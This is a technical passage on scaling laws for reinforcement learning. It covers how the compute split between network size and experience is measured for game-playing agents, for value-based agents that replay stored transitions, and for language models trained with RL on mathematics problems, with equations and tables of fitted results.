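Hilton and colleagues applied it to three kinds of task. The first used StarPilot, CoinRun and FruitBot, three games from Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. The second was a one-against-one version of Dota 2, a complex battle game, with up to 82.6 billion interactions per run. The third was a toy task in which the agent sees a handwritten digit and gets a reward of 1 for naming it correctly.

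The exponent for the best network size was about 0.76 for Dota 2 and between 0.66 and 0.80 for the digit task. For Procgen, it was between 0.40 and 0.65 when they made the networks wider, but making them deeper gave different results:

| Game | Wider, easy | Wider, hard | Deeper, easy | Deeper, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| StarPilot | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
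| FruitBot | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The hard version of CoinRun has one of the lowest exponents for width and the highest for depth. The choice of performance measure had a smaller effect. Using CoinRun's natural measure, the ratio of failures to successes, raised its exponents for width to 0.53 and 0.48. Using skill ratings for Dota 2 lowered its exponent from 0.76 to 0.73.

Hilton and colleagues warn against relying on the exact exponents. They estimated the performance of short runs from points partway through long ones, as Kaplan's team had done, because separate runs for every budget would have taken too much compute. They tried to reduce the resulting error with a schedule that worked well for many run lengths. The exponents also depended on which part of training they fitted, and some of the larger networks never trained for long enough to be the best choice at any budget. Reinforcement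 learning is also noisy, and they had only one run for each network size in Dota 2.

Hilton and colleagues also counted only the part of the network they were scaling, which for Dota 2 left out the embedding layer. Leaving out embeddings raised Kaplan's exponent, so it may have raised this one too. They thought careful measurement might give an exponent of about 0.5 for every task, but they could not confirm this from their results.

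### Why some tasks need far more experience

The coefficients, which determine how much training a network of a given size needs, differed far more than the exponents did. Hilton and colleagues estimate that a network has to train about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 than on the digit task to be compute-optimal. For a network with 100,000 parameters, their fitted equations give the following:

| Task | Best compute budget | Interactions | Interactions per parameter |
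|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2.7 × 10¹³ FLOPs | 11 million | 110 |
| Dota 2 | 5.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs | 69 billion | 690,000 |

The gap is even larger in interactions than in compute because the digit network used three times as many operations per parameter for each interaction. No fixed ratio like twenty tokens per parameter can hold across tasks this different, even if they all had the same exponent.

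Hilton and colleagues think much of the gap comes from the horizon length, which is roughly how far ahead an action's consequences must be tracked. When a reward arrives, the training algorithm has to determine which earlier actions led to it. The more actions it considers, the more unrelated events affect its estimate of how good each action was.

They tested this on the digit task, where each answer affects only its own reward. They made the agent count later rewards as well, with each successive reward worth γ times as much as the one before. For a horizon of h steps, they set γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1). Since later rewards have nothing to do with the current answer, they only add noise, with a variance of

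$$(\gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots)\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{reward}) = \frac{1}{4}\left(h + \frac{1}{h} - 2\right)\mathrm{Var}(\text{reward})$$

The noise is zero when h is 1 and grows almost in proportion to h when h is large. If the variance of the gradient doubles, a batch twice as large cancels the effect. The number of interactions needed to reach a given level of performance should therefore be a constant plus an amount proportional to the horizon:

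$$T \approx u + v\,h$$

Here u is the experience the task would need even with immediate feedback, and v is the extra experience needed for each step of the horizon. The number of interactions needed for 99% accuracy followed this line closely for horizons up to 256, though less closely for short horizons and large networks.

Once the term proportional to the horizon, vh, is much larger than the constant term, u, doubling the horizon doubles the interactions needed by a network of any size. The best compute budget for each size also doubles, so the exponent relating network size to compute stays the same. In the experiments, however, the exponent fell from 0.80 at a horizon of 1 to 0.66 at a horizon of 256. Hilton and colleagues attribute some of this fall to larger networks that had not trained for long enough.

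A longer horizon is a plausible reason for the difference between tasks, but the digit experiment doesn't show that it can account for a factor of 2,000. According to the fitted equations, going from a horizon of 1 to 256 multiplied the best compute budget by only 2.5 for a network of 100,000 parameters and by 5 for one of a million. The digit task also involves no exploration, because the agent's actions don't change what it sees next. In Dota 2, an agent may have to play for a long time before it finds a useful strategy.

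### When the environment is expensive

These budgets count only the compute used by the network, but running a simulator or a robot has a cost too. Suppose that one interaction with the environment costs as much as running a network with N_e parameters. The total cost is then proportional to (N + N_e)T, and the balance condition gains a factor of 1 + N_e/N:

$$\left(1 + \frac{N_e}{N}\right)\alpha\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha} = \beta\left(\frac{T_c}{T}\right)^{\beta}$$

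Increasing the number of interactions by 1% raises the total cost by 1%, while making the network 1% larger raises only the part spent on the network. An environment that is expensive to run therefore favours a larger network trained on fewer interactions. For language models, serving costs have the opposite effect and favour a smaller model trained on more data.

When the network is much larger than N_e, the extra factor is close to 1 and the usual power law returns. Hilton and colleagues conclude that it is usually wasteful to train a network that takes much less compute to run than its environment. But a larger network can save only a limited amount of experience. They estimate that even an infinitely wide network would need about half as many interactions as their largest one to match its final performance on StarPilot. Storing transitions and learning from them repeatedly can also reduce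 the amount of new experience needed.

### IsoFLOP curves for agents

A Google DeepMind study from October 2026, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, avoided several of the problems in Hilton's measurements. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues gave every run its own learning-rate schedule, tuned the training settings for each budget, and tested their predictions on larger runs. They used one algorithm, A2C, in which a network learns both to choose actions and to estimate future reward.

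They trained agents on StarPilot and on Craftax, a survival game that Matthews, Beukman and colleagues introduced in *Craftax* (2024). A Craftax player gathers materials, makes tools and fights through nine randomly generated floors. The game has 65 achievements, each worth 1 to 8 points depending on difficulty, and the maximum reward is 226.

Zheng's team first tried 49 combinations of batch size and learning rate with four network sizes at each small budget. The best batch size grew with compute C, as C^0.39 for StarPilot and C^0.26 for Craftax, while the best learning rate changed much less. Fits to budgets up to 10¹⁶ FLOPs predicted good settings for 10¹⁷. On Craftax, the predicted settings gave a return of 63.5, compared with 64.8 for the best settings in the search.

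They then used Hoffmann's isoFLOP method, with ten runs for each network size at each budget. Their measure of size was M, the number of FLOPs spent on each frame of the game during training, so that C = MT. The best size grew as

$$M \propto C^{0.44} \ \text{(StarPilot)} \qquad\qquad M \propto C^{0.43} \ \text{(Craftax)}$$

Ten times the compute therefore calls for about 2.7 times the network size and 3.7 times the frames.

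To measure performance, they adapted Elo to single-player games. Two agents played the same 1,024 levels separately, and the one with the higher return on a level won that level. They rated all the agents from these results and set a random policy's rating to zero. The best rating rose by 241 points for every tenfold increase in compute on StarPilot and by 224 on Craftax. Average return was much harder to predict, and on Craftax a straight line did not even fit the smaller runs.

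The team fitted these laws to budgets between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOPs and tested them at 10 and 100 times the largest of those:

| Test | StarPilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted size at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, against the best size | 31% too large | 3% too large |
| Elo at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, predicted and measured | 1,152 and 1,111 | 2,043 and 2,088 |
| Elo at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, predicted and measured | 1,393 and 1,312 | 2,267 and 2,186 |

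The error in size reduced performance only slightly. An agent of the predicted size would beat one of the best size in 49% of comparisons on StarPilot and 46% on Craftax. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, both ratings were about 80 points lower than predicted, which changes the expected win rate by 11 percentage points.

The Craftax result at 10¹⁹ FLOPs supports the scaling law less strongly than it appears to. Because the rating at 10¹⁸ was higher than predicted, the last tenfold increase in compute added only 98 points, less than half of the expected 224. Ratings may be starting to grow more slowly than the law predicts, or the network may have been the wrong size. The team trained only one size at this budget, so they tested the predicted rating but not the predicted split.

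Even so, these are the most careful measurements of the split for agents that learn from fresh experience, and they put it close to equal. After a hundredfold increase in compute, the recommended model sizes for exponents of 0.44 and 0.50 differ by a factor of only 1.3. For StarPilot, Hilton and colleagues had found exponents of 0.54 to 0.65 with wider networks. Better measurement probably explains part of the drop, as it did for language, but it is unclear how much, because the two teams also used different algorithms and different measures of size and performance.

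The Craftax agent at 10¹⁹ FLOPs earned 54.0% of the maximum reward, while the best previously published agent earned 20.6%. (*Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) gives 18% for the earlier agent.) The new agent learned from 135 billion frames and the earlier one from 4 billion, so the record shows what more compute can do but is little evidence of efficient data use.

More frames alone would probably not have been enough. Matthews and colleagues had trained one of their agents for 10 billion steps instead of 1 billion and found almost no improvement. Training settings may be part of the reason. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026) reports that PPO, a widely used algorithm, stops improving too early unless each update to the policy gets smaller as the budget grows. Running more copies of the environment in parallel is one way to do this, and Zheng's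 team enlarged their batches that way. If researchers keep the settings fixed, their scaling exponents may partly reflect this stagnation.

### When one reward crowds out another

At small budgets on Craftax, the best network size did not grow steadily with compute. Of the two networks Zheng and colleagues compared, the larger did better at 10¹⁴ FLOPs, the smaller at 3 × 10¹⁴, and the larger again at 10¹⁵. Someone who had tested only the first two budgets would have concluded that networks should shrink as compute grows.

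The researchers think the game's rules caused this. On most floors, the player has to defeat eight enemies to open the way down. On the first floor it is always open, but it is inside a mountain and hard to reach. Agents first learn to fight. Later they learn to reach the dungeon below, where the rewards are higher, and they stop fighting on the way because they no longer need to. Matthews and colleagues had already noticed that their stronger agents defeated fewer zombies as training went on.

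A language model has to keep predicting everything in its training text, so learning more takes more capacity. The Craftax agent, once it learned to avoid fights, could reuse the capacity it had needed for fighting. A larger network then helped little, and a smaller one could train on more frames with the same compute. The agents' achievements fit this account. They rarely entered the dungeon at 10¹⁴ FLOPs, but at 3 × 10¹⁴ they had learned to enter it while avoiding fights.

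Zheng and colleagues link this to a problem that Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, had described. It arises when learning one skill sets back another and the agent's current behaviour determines what it can learn next. In their simplest example, an agent faces two situations with a different correct action in each, and one parameter affects its choice in both. If J₁ and J₂ are the chances of choosing correctly in each situation, J₁ changes at the rate

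$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = 2x_1^2 - x_1x_2, \qquad x_i = J_i(1 - J_i)$$

and J₂ follows the same equation with the two swapped. Suppose that J₁ is 2% and J₂ is 10%. Then J₂ rises while J₁ falls, even though the agent gets the same reward for both. Only when J₂ is close to 100% does its interference fade, and by then the agent so rarely makes the correct choice in the first situation that it gets almost no reward to learn from. With J₂ at 100%, J₁ improves about 160 times more slowly at 2% than at 50%. The total return hardly changes during this time, so the learning curve has a long plateau.

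With supervised learning, the same network has no such plateau. Each example shows the correct answer, so the network can learn it without first choosing it by chance.

Zheng and colleagues say only that the Craftax pattern resembles this problem, and they did not test the link directly. They argue that scaling in reinforcement learning depends on how an environment's rewards and rules fit together, so one law may not hold for every environment. The algorithm also matters, since agents trained with a different one might keep fighting while they learned to reach the dungeon. A small change to the game could have a similar effect. If the way down from the first floor had also opened only after eight kills, agents could not have given up fighting, and the smaller network might never have pulled ahead.

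## What changes when an agent reuses stored transitions?

The agents in the last section learned from each batch of experience and then threw it away. That is wasteful when the experience comes from a slow simulator or a real robot. An agent can instead store its transitions and learn from each one many times.

### Targets from a copy of the network

Most agents that do this are value-based. A network, Q, takes a situation s and an action a and predicts the total reward the agent will collect from then on, with later rewards counting slightly less. Nobody supplies the correct answer. The agent makes its own target, y, from a stored transition by adding the reward r to the value that a copy of the network, Q̄, predicts for the next situation s′:

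$$y = r + \gamma\,\bar{Q}(s', a'), \qquad \text{error} = \left(y - Q(s,a)\right)^2$$

Here a′ is the action the current policy would choose in s′, and γ is a discount just below 1. Suppose Q predicts 10, the reward is 1, the copy predicts 12 and γ is 0.99. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 12 = 12.88, so the update raises Q's prediction from 10 towards that target. This method is called temporal-difference (TD) learning. The copy follows the main network slowly, so the targets do not jump after every update.

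A transition remains useful after the policy has changed, because the reward and the next situation are facts about the environment. But any error in the network's copy goes into the targets, and the network learns it. In *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026) trained agents on a maze task where every reward is −1 or 0, so no true value can be above zero. In 14 of 15 runs with ordinary TD learning, the average prediction rose above zero and kept growing, to more than 900.

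### A third factor in the budget

With stored transitions, the agent can make as many updates as it likes for each new one it collects. The number of updates per new transition is the updates-to-data ratio, σ. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, estimate the compute as

$$C \approx 10\,N B\,\sigma T$$

where B is the number of transitions in a batch. The multiplier is 10 instead of the 6 used for text because each update needs extra forward passes. The agent replays each transition σB times on average, which is 512 times for two updates per transition and batches of 256.

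Rybkin's team kept the network size fixed and varied σ on 12 simulated control tasks, using three algorithms. The number of transitions needed to reach a given return fell as a power law with a floor:

$$T(\sigma) = T_{\min} + \left(\frac{a}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha}$$

T_min is the amount of experience the task requires no matter how many updates the agent makes, and a and α are fitted constants. More updates therefore reduce the data needed but usually require more compute. The team could predict this trade-off for values of σ outside the fitted range.

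The prediction depends on adjusting the batch size and learning rate, whose best values both fall as σ rises, following power laws. Rybkin and colleagues attribute the smaller batch size to overfitting, because large batches and frequent updates both make the agent replay the same transitions more often. They attribute the lower learning rate to a loss of plasticity, in which a network that has made many large updates becomes worse at fitting new targets. The critical batch size, which is useful for text, did not predict the best batch size here.

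If the best batch size falls as σ^(−p), substituting both laws into the compute formula gives

$$C \;\propto\; T_{\min}\,\sigma^{1-p} + a^{\alpha}\,\sigma^{1-p-\alpha}$$

When p is below 1, the first term grows with σ. If p + α is more than 1, the second term shrinks as σ grows, so compute has a minimum at some value of σ. Below that value, making fewer updates requires more data and more compute. The team saw such a minimum on one of their three groups of tasks.

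### Why large batches hurt small networks

Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) also varied the network size in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*. They studied 17 simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid robot crawl or a dog trot. On four of them, they tested network widths from 256 to 2,048 and 1 to 8 updates per transition, trying several batch sizes for each combination. They held out a width of 4,096 and 16 updates per transition to test their predictions. For the other 13 tasks, they reused another team's runs, all with a batch size of 128, so those results are weaker evidence about the best settings.

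A second set of transitions, which the agent never trained on, was used to check for overfitting. On h1-crawl, the crawling task, larger batches lowered the error on the training transitions at every network width, but at widths 256 and 512 the error on the unseen transitions stopped falling or rose. Wider networks could use larger batches before this happened.

Fu's team call the effect TD-overfitting and blame the targets. Ordinary overfitting does not explain it, since larger networks can memorise more of their training data, yet they had lower errors on both sets. A small network has to use the same internal features for many different situations, so correcting one prediction disturbs others. The copy soon picks up these disturbances and passes them into the next targets. A large batch makes the network fit these poor targets more closely than a small batch does, because the gradient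 is less noisy.

They tested this explanation with a passive critic, a second network that learns from the main network's targets but doesn't affect those targets or the agent's actions. This let them vary the size of the network making the targets separately from the size of the one learning them, and the first mattered much more. When the main network had a width of 512, even a passive critic of width 2,048 predicted unseen targets only slightly better than a smaller one. With a main network of width 2,048, passive critics of width 512 or 1,024 did quite well.

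The experiment is good evidence that the targets cause much of the problem. But it measures how well a network predicts the targets without comparing the targets to actual reward, so part of the difference could be that a large network's targets are easier to learn.

### How much the best batch size depends on network size

Fu and colleagues fitted the largest batch size that avoids this overfitting with

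$$B^{*} \approx \frac{c\,\sigma^{-p}}{1 + g\,N^{-q}}$$

where c, g, p and q are positive constants for each task. The best batch shrinks with more updates and grows with network size up to a limit. Their constants give these values:

| Task | 1 million parameters, 1 update | 10 million parameters, 1 update | 10 million parameters, 8 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1-crawl | 140 | 900 | 480 |
| humanoid-stand | 470 | 720 | 260 |
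| h1-pole | 630 | 720 | 440 |
| h1-stand | 1,450 | 1,460 | 830 |

Network size has little direct effect on the critical batch size for text, but for agents the effect varies a great deal between tasks. On h1-crawl, a network ten times larger can use batches more than six times larger. On h1-pole and h1-stand, size makes little difference over this range, although the fitted curve for h1-stand drops steeply below about 700,000 parameters.

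The rule for predicting the best batch size had an average error of 49%, little better than the 55% of a simple power law. Much of this error is harmless because many batch sizes work almost equally well. Training with batches 8 to 16 times larger than the best took 30% more transitions on average, and training with batches 8 to 16 times smaller took 52% more.

### Dividing compute between size and updates

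To find the best split, Fu's team extended Rybkin's law with a penalty for having too few parameters:

$$T(\sigma, N) = T_{\min} + \left(\frac{a}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha} + \left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}$$

This has the same form as Hoffmann's formula, but it gives the amount of data needed to reach a particular return, so each return has its own constants.

The team left batch size out of the compute because hardware can process a batch in parallel, which makes C proportional to σNT. Suppose the agent can collect only T₀ transitions. The cheapest way to reach the return is to make σN as small as possible while keeping the two penalties within T₀ − T_min. At the optimum,

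$$\alpha\left(\frac{a}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha} = \beta\left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}$$

so 1% more updates and 1% more parameters save the same number of transitions. Combining this with the limit on data gives

$$\sigma^{*} = a\left(\frac{1+\alpha/\beta}{T_0 - T_{\min}}\right)^{1/\alpha} \qquad N^{*} = b\left(\frac{1+\beta/\alpha}{T_0 - T_{\min}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Saving data takes more and more compute as T₀ approaches its floor, T_min. If both exponents were 0.5, halving the excess over T_min would take four times the updates per transition and four times the parameters, or 16 times the compute per transition.

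On the four tasks with full experiments, the law's predictions of the data needed were off by an average of 10.0% for the settings used in the fit, 14.9% for settings in between, and 18.0% for larger networks or more updates than the fit had included. With the same compute, increasing only the number of updates needed 26% more data than the recommended split, and increasing only the network size needed 11% more. Keeping the recommended split but never adjusting the batch size needed 3% more.

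These differences are modest, and the team found that many combinations of size and updates worked about equally well. They suggest starting with a larger network and slightly more updates. But larger networks work best with larger batches, and the team's measure of compute leaves out batch size, so it understates the extra computation these networks need. By the fitted rule for h1-crawl, going from 1 million to 10 million parameters at the best batch size multiplies the arithmetic in each update by about 67, compared with 10 if batch size is ignored. This matters little if the hardware has spare capacity, but a developer who pays for every operation should probably choose a smaller network than the team recommends.

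The law also cannot describe cases where a larger network does worse. On humanoid-stand, a network of width 2,048 did worse than one of width 1,024 when there were few updates per transition.

When the agent can collect more data, the team minimise the sum of training compute and simulator use, counting each simulator step as the compute the hardware could have done in the same time. This ranges from 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs on humanoid-stand to 2 × 10¹² on h1-crawl. The best model size and number of updates again follow power laws in the total budget, but the exponents differ between tasks, with no sign yet of a common exponent like the one for text. Zheng and colleagues leave open whether their results for agents that learn from fresh experience extend to value-based agents.

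The additive power laws and the balanced optimum carry over from text, but unlike the next token in a document, the target for a stored transition changes whenever the network copy that computes it does. Text also loses most of its training value after a few dozen passes at most, whereas these agents replay each transition hundreds of times. Transitions may stay useful for so long partly because a better copy can give them better targets.

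### Ways around poor targets

If large batches do harm because the targets are poor, an agent that does not train toward its own predictions should tolerate large batches better. Park, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming*, tested such an agent on fixed datasets. Their method looks for the lowest values consistent with the rewards in the data, so it uses no separate copy of the network to supply targets. It kept working with batches of up to 8,192 transitions, while the success rates of two TD methods fell to zero at 2,048 to 4,096. This fits Fu's explanation, although the methods also differ in other ways.

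Large batches can hurt performance even when the network is large. Park (2026), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling*, trained value-based agents on ten Atari games. For the largest network, quadrupling a fixed batch size lowered the score in six games. Starting with small batches and enlarging them as the policy stabilized beat the default batch size in nine. But these agents learned from recent experience without a long-term store, and made the same number of updates for each round of data collection. Larger batches therefore also meant fewer updates per transition, which may explain some of the lower scores.

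Abraham and colleagues also found that larger batches did not help ordinary TD learning and sometimes hurt it. They got better results by replaying longer sequences of stored transitions. Acting optimally from the start can't be worse on average than copying a recorded sequence of actions and then acting optimally. The rewards in the sequence therefore set limits on the network's predictions, and training penalises predictions that break them. On the maze task, sequences of 64 steps raised the success rate from 0% to 75.7%. Adding up the recorded rewards over several steps before using the network copy's prediction reached 38.4% at best, with 4 steps, and only 6.1% with 64. That method assumes the agent will repeat the recorded actions, even poor ones.

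Compute can also go into each prediction. *floq* (2025) describes a network that refines its value estimate over eight steps. This network outperformed a group of eight ordinary networks with the same total compute per estimate.

### When experience is cheap

Fast simulators change the best choice again. *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,024 simulated environments in parallel and made only two updates for every 1,024 new transitions. With batches of 2,048, it replayed each transition about four times on average. Its network had 2.5 million parameters, at least five times the usual size for such agents, and was kept stable by limiting the size of its weights, internal features and gradients.

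Across more than 60 tasks, FlashSAC did about as well as PPO on simple robots and much better on complex ones such as humanoids and dexterous hands. PPO learns only from fresh experience. FlashSAC also cut the time needed to train a humanoid to walk from hours to minutes. The lowest rate Fu's team tested, one update per transition, is about 500 times FlashSAC's, so their fitted law may not hold for this kind of training.

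## How does a language model improve with reinforcement-learning compute?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers to problems, a checker marks them, and training makes the successful answers more likely. The model produces its own training data, so it needs no simulator or robot, but producing the data takes a large part of the compute budget.

### The training loop

For mathematics problems, one round of training goes as follows. The developer draws a batch of problems, and the model writes several answers to each, often with thousands of tokens of reasoning before the final result. Each complete answer is a rollout. A program compares the final result with the known solution and marks it right or wrong. (Where no program can check the answer, developers use a learned reward model.)

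GRPO, a widely used algorithm, then scores each rollout against the others for the same problem:

$$a_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here r_i is the reward for rollout i, and r̄ and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If 4 of 16 rollouts are correct, each correct one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the rollouts with positive scores and lowers the probability of every token in the others. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem in that round.

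Generation takes 2N FLOPs per token and training takes 6N, so generation is a quarter of the arithmetic. It takes far more than a quarter of the GPU time, however, because it leaves much of the hardware idle, as it does when a model serves users. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a run typically used 80 GPUs, of which 64 generated rollouts and 16 updated the model. If both groups were equally busy and every rollout was used in an update, each FLOP of generation took about 12 times as much GPU time as a FLOP of training.

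### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri's team spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the study. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, from which they held out 1,000 for testing. Every 100 updates, they measured the pass rate, which is the share of correct answers when the model tries each held-out problem 16 times. The pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

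$$R = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{b}}$$

The equation describes one model trained on one set of problems, with compute C in GPU-hours. R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and R_max is the pass rate that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and b sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

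For the team's standard recipe, the fitted midpoint was 2,542 GPU-hours, the steepness 1.92 and the ceiling 0.610. Suppose that the model starts with a pass rate of 0.30, a value assumed here for illustration. After 5,000 GPU-hours the curve gives

$$R = 0.30 + \frac{0.31}{1 + (2{,}542/5{,}000)^{1.92}} = 0.30 + \frac{0.31}{1.273} \approx 0.54$$

The standard recipe uses 768 rollouts for each update. With 2,048 rollouts, the midpoint was 10,909 GPU-hours, the steepness 1.70 and the ceiling 0.645. From the same assumed start, the two curves give these pass rates:

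| Compute (GPU-hours) | 768 rollouts per update | 2,048 rollouts per update |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 50,000 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The larger batch starts far behind the smaller one and overtakes it at around 40,000 GPU-hours. A developer who compared them after 5,000 GPU-hours would choose the smaller batch, even though its performance levels off lower.

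Pretraining studies usually fit a power law, which here would be R = R_max − k/C^b. Khatri and colleagues give three reasons for preferring the sigmoid. A pass rate can't go below zero, but the power law falls without limit as compute shrinks, so it can only describe the later part of a run. Dropping the early part leaves few measurements to fit, since even their longest run had only about 75. The power law's predicted ceiling also depended heavily on where the fit started. For that run, it was 1.0 when the fit covered 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours and 0.74 when the fit started at 5,000. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times, and the actual curve levelled off near 0.65.

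The two forms agree late in training. When C is much larger than C_mid, the sigmoid becomes

$$R_{\max} - R \approx (R_{\max} - R_0)\left(\frac{C_{\text{mid}}}{C}\right)^{b}$$

which is a power law in the distance to the ceiling. The exponent is far larger than in pretraining. With b = 1.7, ten times the compute removes 98% of the remaining gap, whereas ten times the tokens removes only 57% of the data penalty in the corrected three-term formula for text. Loss keeps falling slowly over many orders of magnitude, but a reinforcement-learning run on fixed problems has little left to gain once its compute is ten times the midpoint.

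In the main test of their curve, the team fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the run with 2,048 rollouts per update, then continued training to 100,000. The measured pass rates stayed close to the prediction, but the test was not very demanding because the curve had nearly flattened. For any starting pass rate between 0.2 and 0.4, the fitted values imply a rise of only about 1 to 2 percentage points over the second half of the run. Repeated runs of the standard recipe gave ceilings that varied by almost as much, and the team allow an error of 0.02. They also successfully extrapolated a larger model's curve from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. These results show that the recipe stays stable for a long time and that its ceiling can be estimated partway through, but not that anyone can forecast a run from one with a hundredth of the compute, as researchers have done for pretraining loss.

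### What raises the ceiling and what only saves time

The fitted values let a developer separate changes that raise the final pass rate from changes that reach the same pass rate sooner.

| Run | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Steepness | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| 512 rollouts per update | 2,818 | 1.77 | 0.605 |
| 2,048 rollouts per update | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
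| Longer answers, about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Larger mixture-of-experts model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

Longer answers and larger batches both raised the ceiling but made early progress slower. A larger model raised it most.

One of the biggest effects came from calculating the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers during both generation and training, which raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The GPUs that generate rollouts and the GPUs that update the model run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The algorithm weights each token by the ratio of these two probabilities to correct for changes in the model since it generated the rollout, so small rounding errors distort the updates.

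The loss function also affected the ceiling. DAPO, a common one, drops a token from the update once the ratio of its new probability to its old one has moved too far in the update's direction. The ceiling with DAPO depended on where that limit was set. An alternative called CISPO caps the token's weight but still trains on it, and its ceiling was much higher and hardly depended on the cap.

Other choices, such as how to average the loss over rollouts, how to scale the scores, and whether to penalise long answers, mostly changed how fast the model improved. Letting the generators keep writing while the model updates also saved a lot of time, but it meant that some rollouts came from a policy up to eight updates old. Since the team measure compute in GPU-hours, a change that keeps the hardware busier counts as more efficient even if the model learns no more from each rollout. They are inconsistent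 about the effect of generating during updates, though, and in an appendix credit it with a higher ceiling.

Whether a choice affects the ceiling or the speed also depends on the rest of the recipe. When the team combined their best choices and then reversed one at a time, every run had a ceiling within 0.02 of the others, including the one without the precision fix. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the fix helped a great deal under the older loss functions and very little under CISPO. Several of the improvements probably protect against the same instability, so removing any one of them does little harm. The early comparisons ran for only about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours unless training was stable enough to continue, so a ceiling such as 0.52 is partly an extrapolation.

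A model's ceiling on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems does not necessarily apply to other tasks. Runs with small batches stopped improving on other mathematics tests while their pass rate on the held-out problems was still rising.

### How many answers to each problem?

A developer with a fixed budget for rollouts has to divide it three ways:

$$\text{total rollouts} = P \times n \times S$$

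where P is the number of problems per batch, n the number of rollouts per problem and S the number of updates. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, searched for the best division in experiments that took about 120,000 GPU-hours. Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it separately on easy problems, which it already solved 30% to 60% of the time, and on hard ones, which it solved at most about 6% of the time. They varied n from 8 to 2,048 and P from 32 to 1,024.

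At small budgets, a few rollouts per problem worked best, because the model could make more updates. These runs improved quickly and then stalled, and runs with more rollouts per problem overtook them. The best n therefore rose with the budget. On logarithmic axes it rose along a nearly straight line before levelling off, and a sigmoid fitted the whole pattern. The web version of the *IsoCompute Playbook* gives the levels for batches of 32 problems:

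| Model and problems | Where the best number of rollouts levelled off |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, easy | 512 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard | 128 |
| Qwen3-4B, easy | 64 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, easy | 16 |

The best value ranges from 16 to 512, so there is no universal figure like twenty tokens per parameter. The best value also depends on the number of training problems. With 500 easy problems instead of 6,000, it fell from 512 to 256 for Qwen2.5-7B, and higher values led to overfitting.

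More rollouts made the model more reliable on easy problems, raising the share it solved on all four attempts. On hard problems, they helped it find rare correct answers, raising the share it solved on at least one of four attempts.

One might expect hard problems to need the most rollouts. Chen, Gao and Wu (2026), in *CoScale-RL*, give the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers, and so teaches the model something, as

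$$1 - p^{\,n} - (1-p)^{\,n}$$

where p is the model's success rate on the problem. At a success rate of 0.1%, a group of 16 is useful only 1.6% of the time, and a 95% chance of even one correct answer takes about 3,000 rollouts. Chen's team estimate that a stable update might take 10,000. But Cheng and colleagues were maximising the average pass rate on a limited budget. Very large groups spend most of that budget on problems the model still can't solve, while smaller groups allow more updates on the problems where it is starting to succeed.

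Before reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues fine-tune the model on several written solutions to each such problem. They start reinforcement learning on a problem only when the model solves it at least 5% of the time. A model with 0.5 billion parameters trained this way solved 14.2% of held-out competition problems, compared with 5.8% for Khatri's recipe after fine-tuning on the same number of solutions, one per problem.

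It is less obvious why large groups should help on easy problems. For a single problem and a simple policy, theory bounds the distance from perfect performance after S updates by roughly

$$\frac{u}{nS} + \frac{v}{S}$$

where u and v are constants. A fixed budget fixes nS, so only the second term can change, and it favours more updates with fewer rollouts each. Cheng's team found the opposite at large budgets and attribute it to interference between problems, the effect that Schaul and colleagues described for agents. With 8 rollouts per problem, some easy problems rose to near-certain success while others fell to zero. With 128 rollouts and the same total, progress was more even.

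They also tested whether large groups help only because they give a more accurate average reward. They generated 256 rollouts per problem to compute the average but trained on only 64 of them, and the result was about the same as generating and training on only 64. They conclude that the benefit comes from exploring more answers, but this does not quite follow, because training on 64 rollouts also gives a noisier gradient than training on 256.

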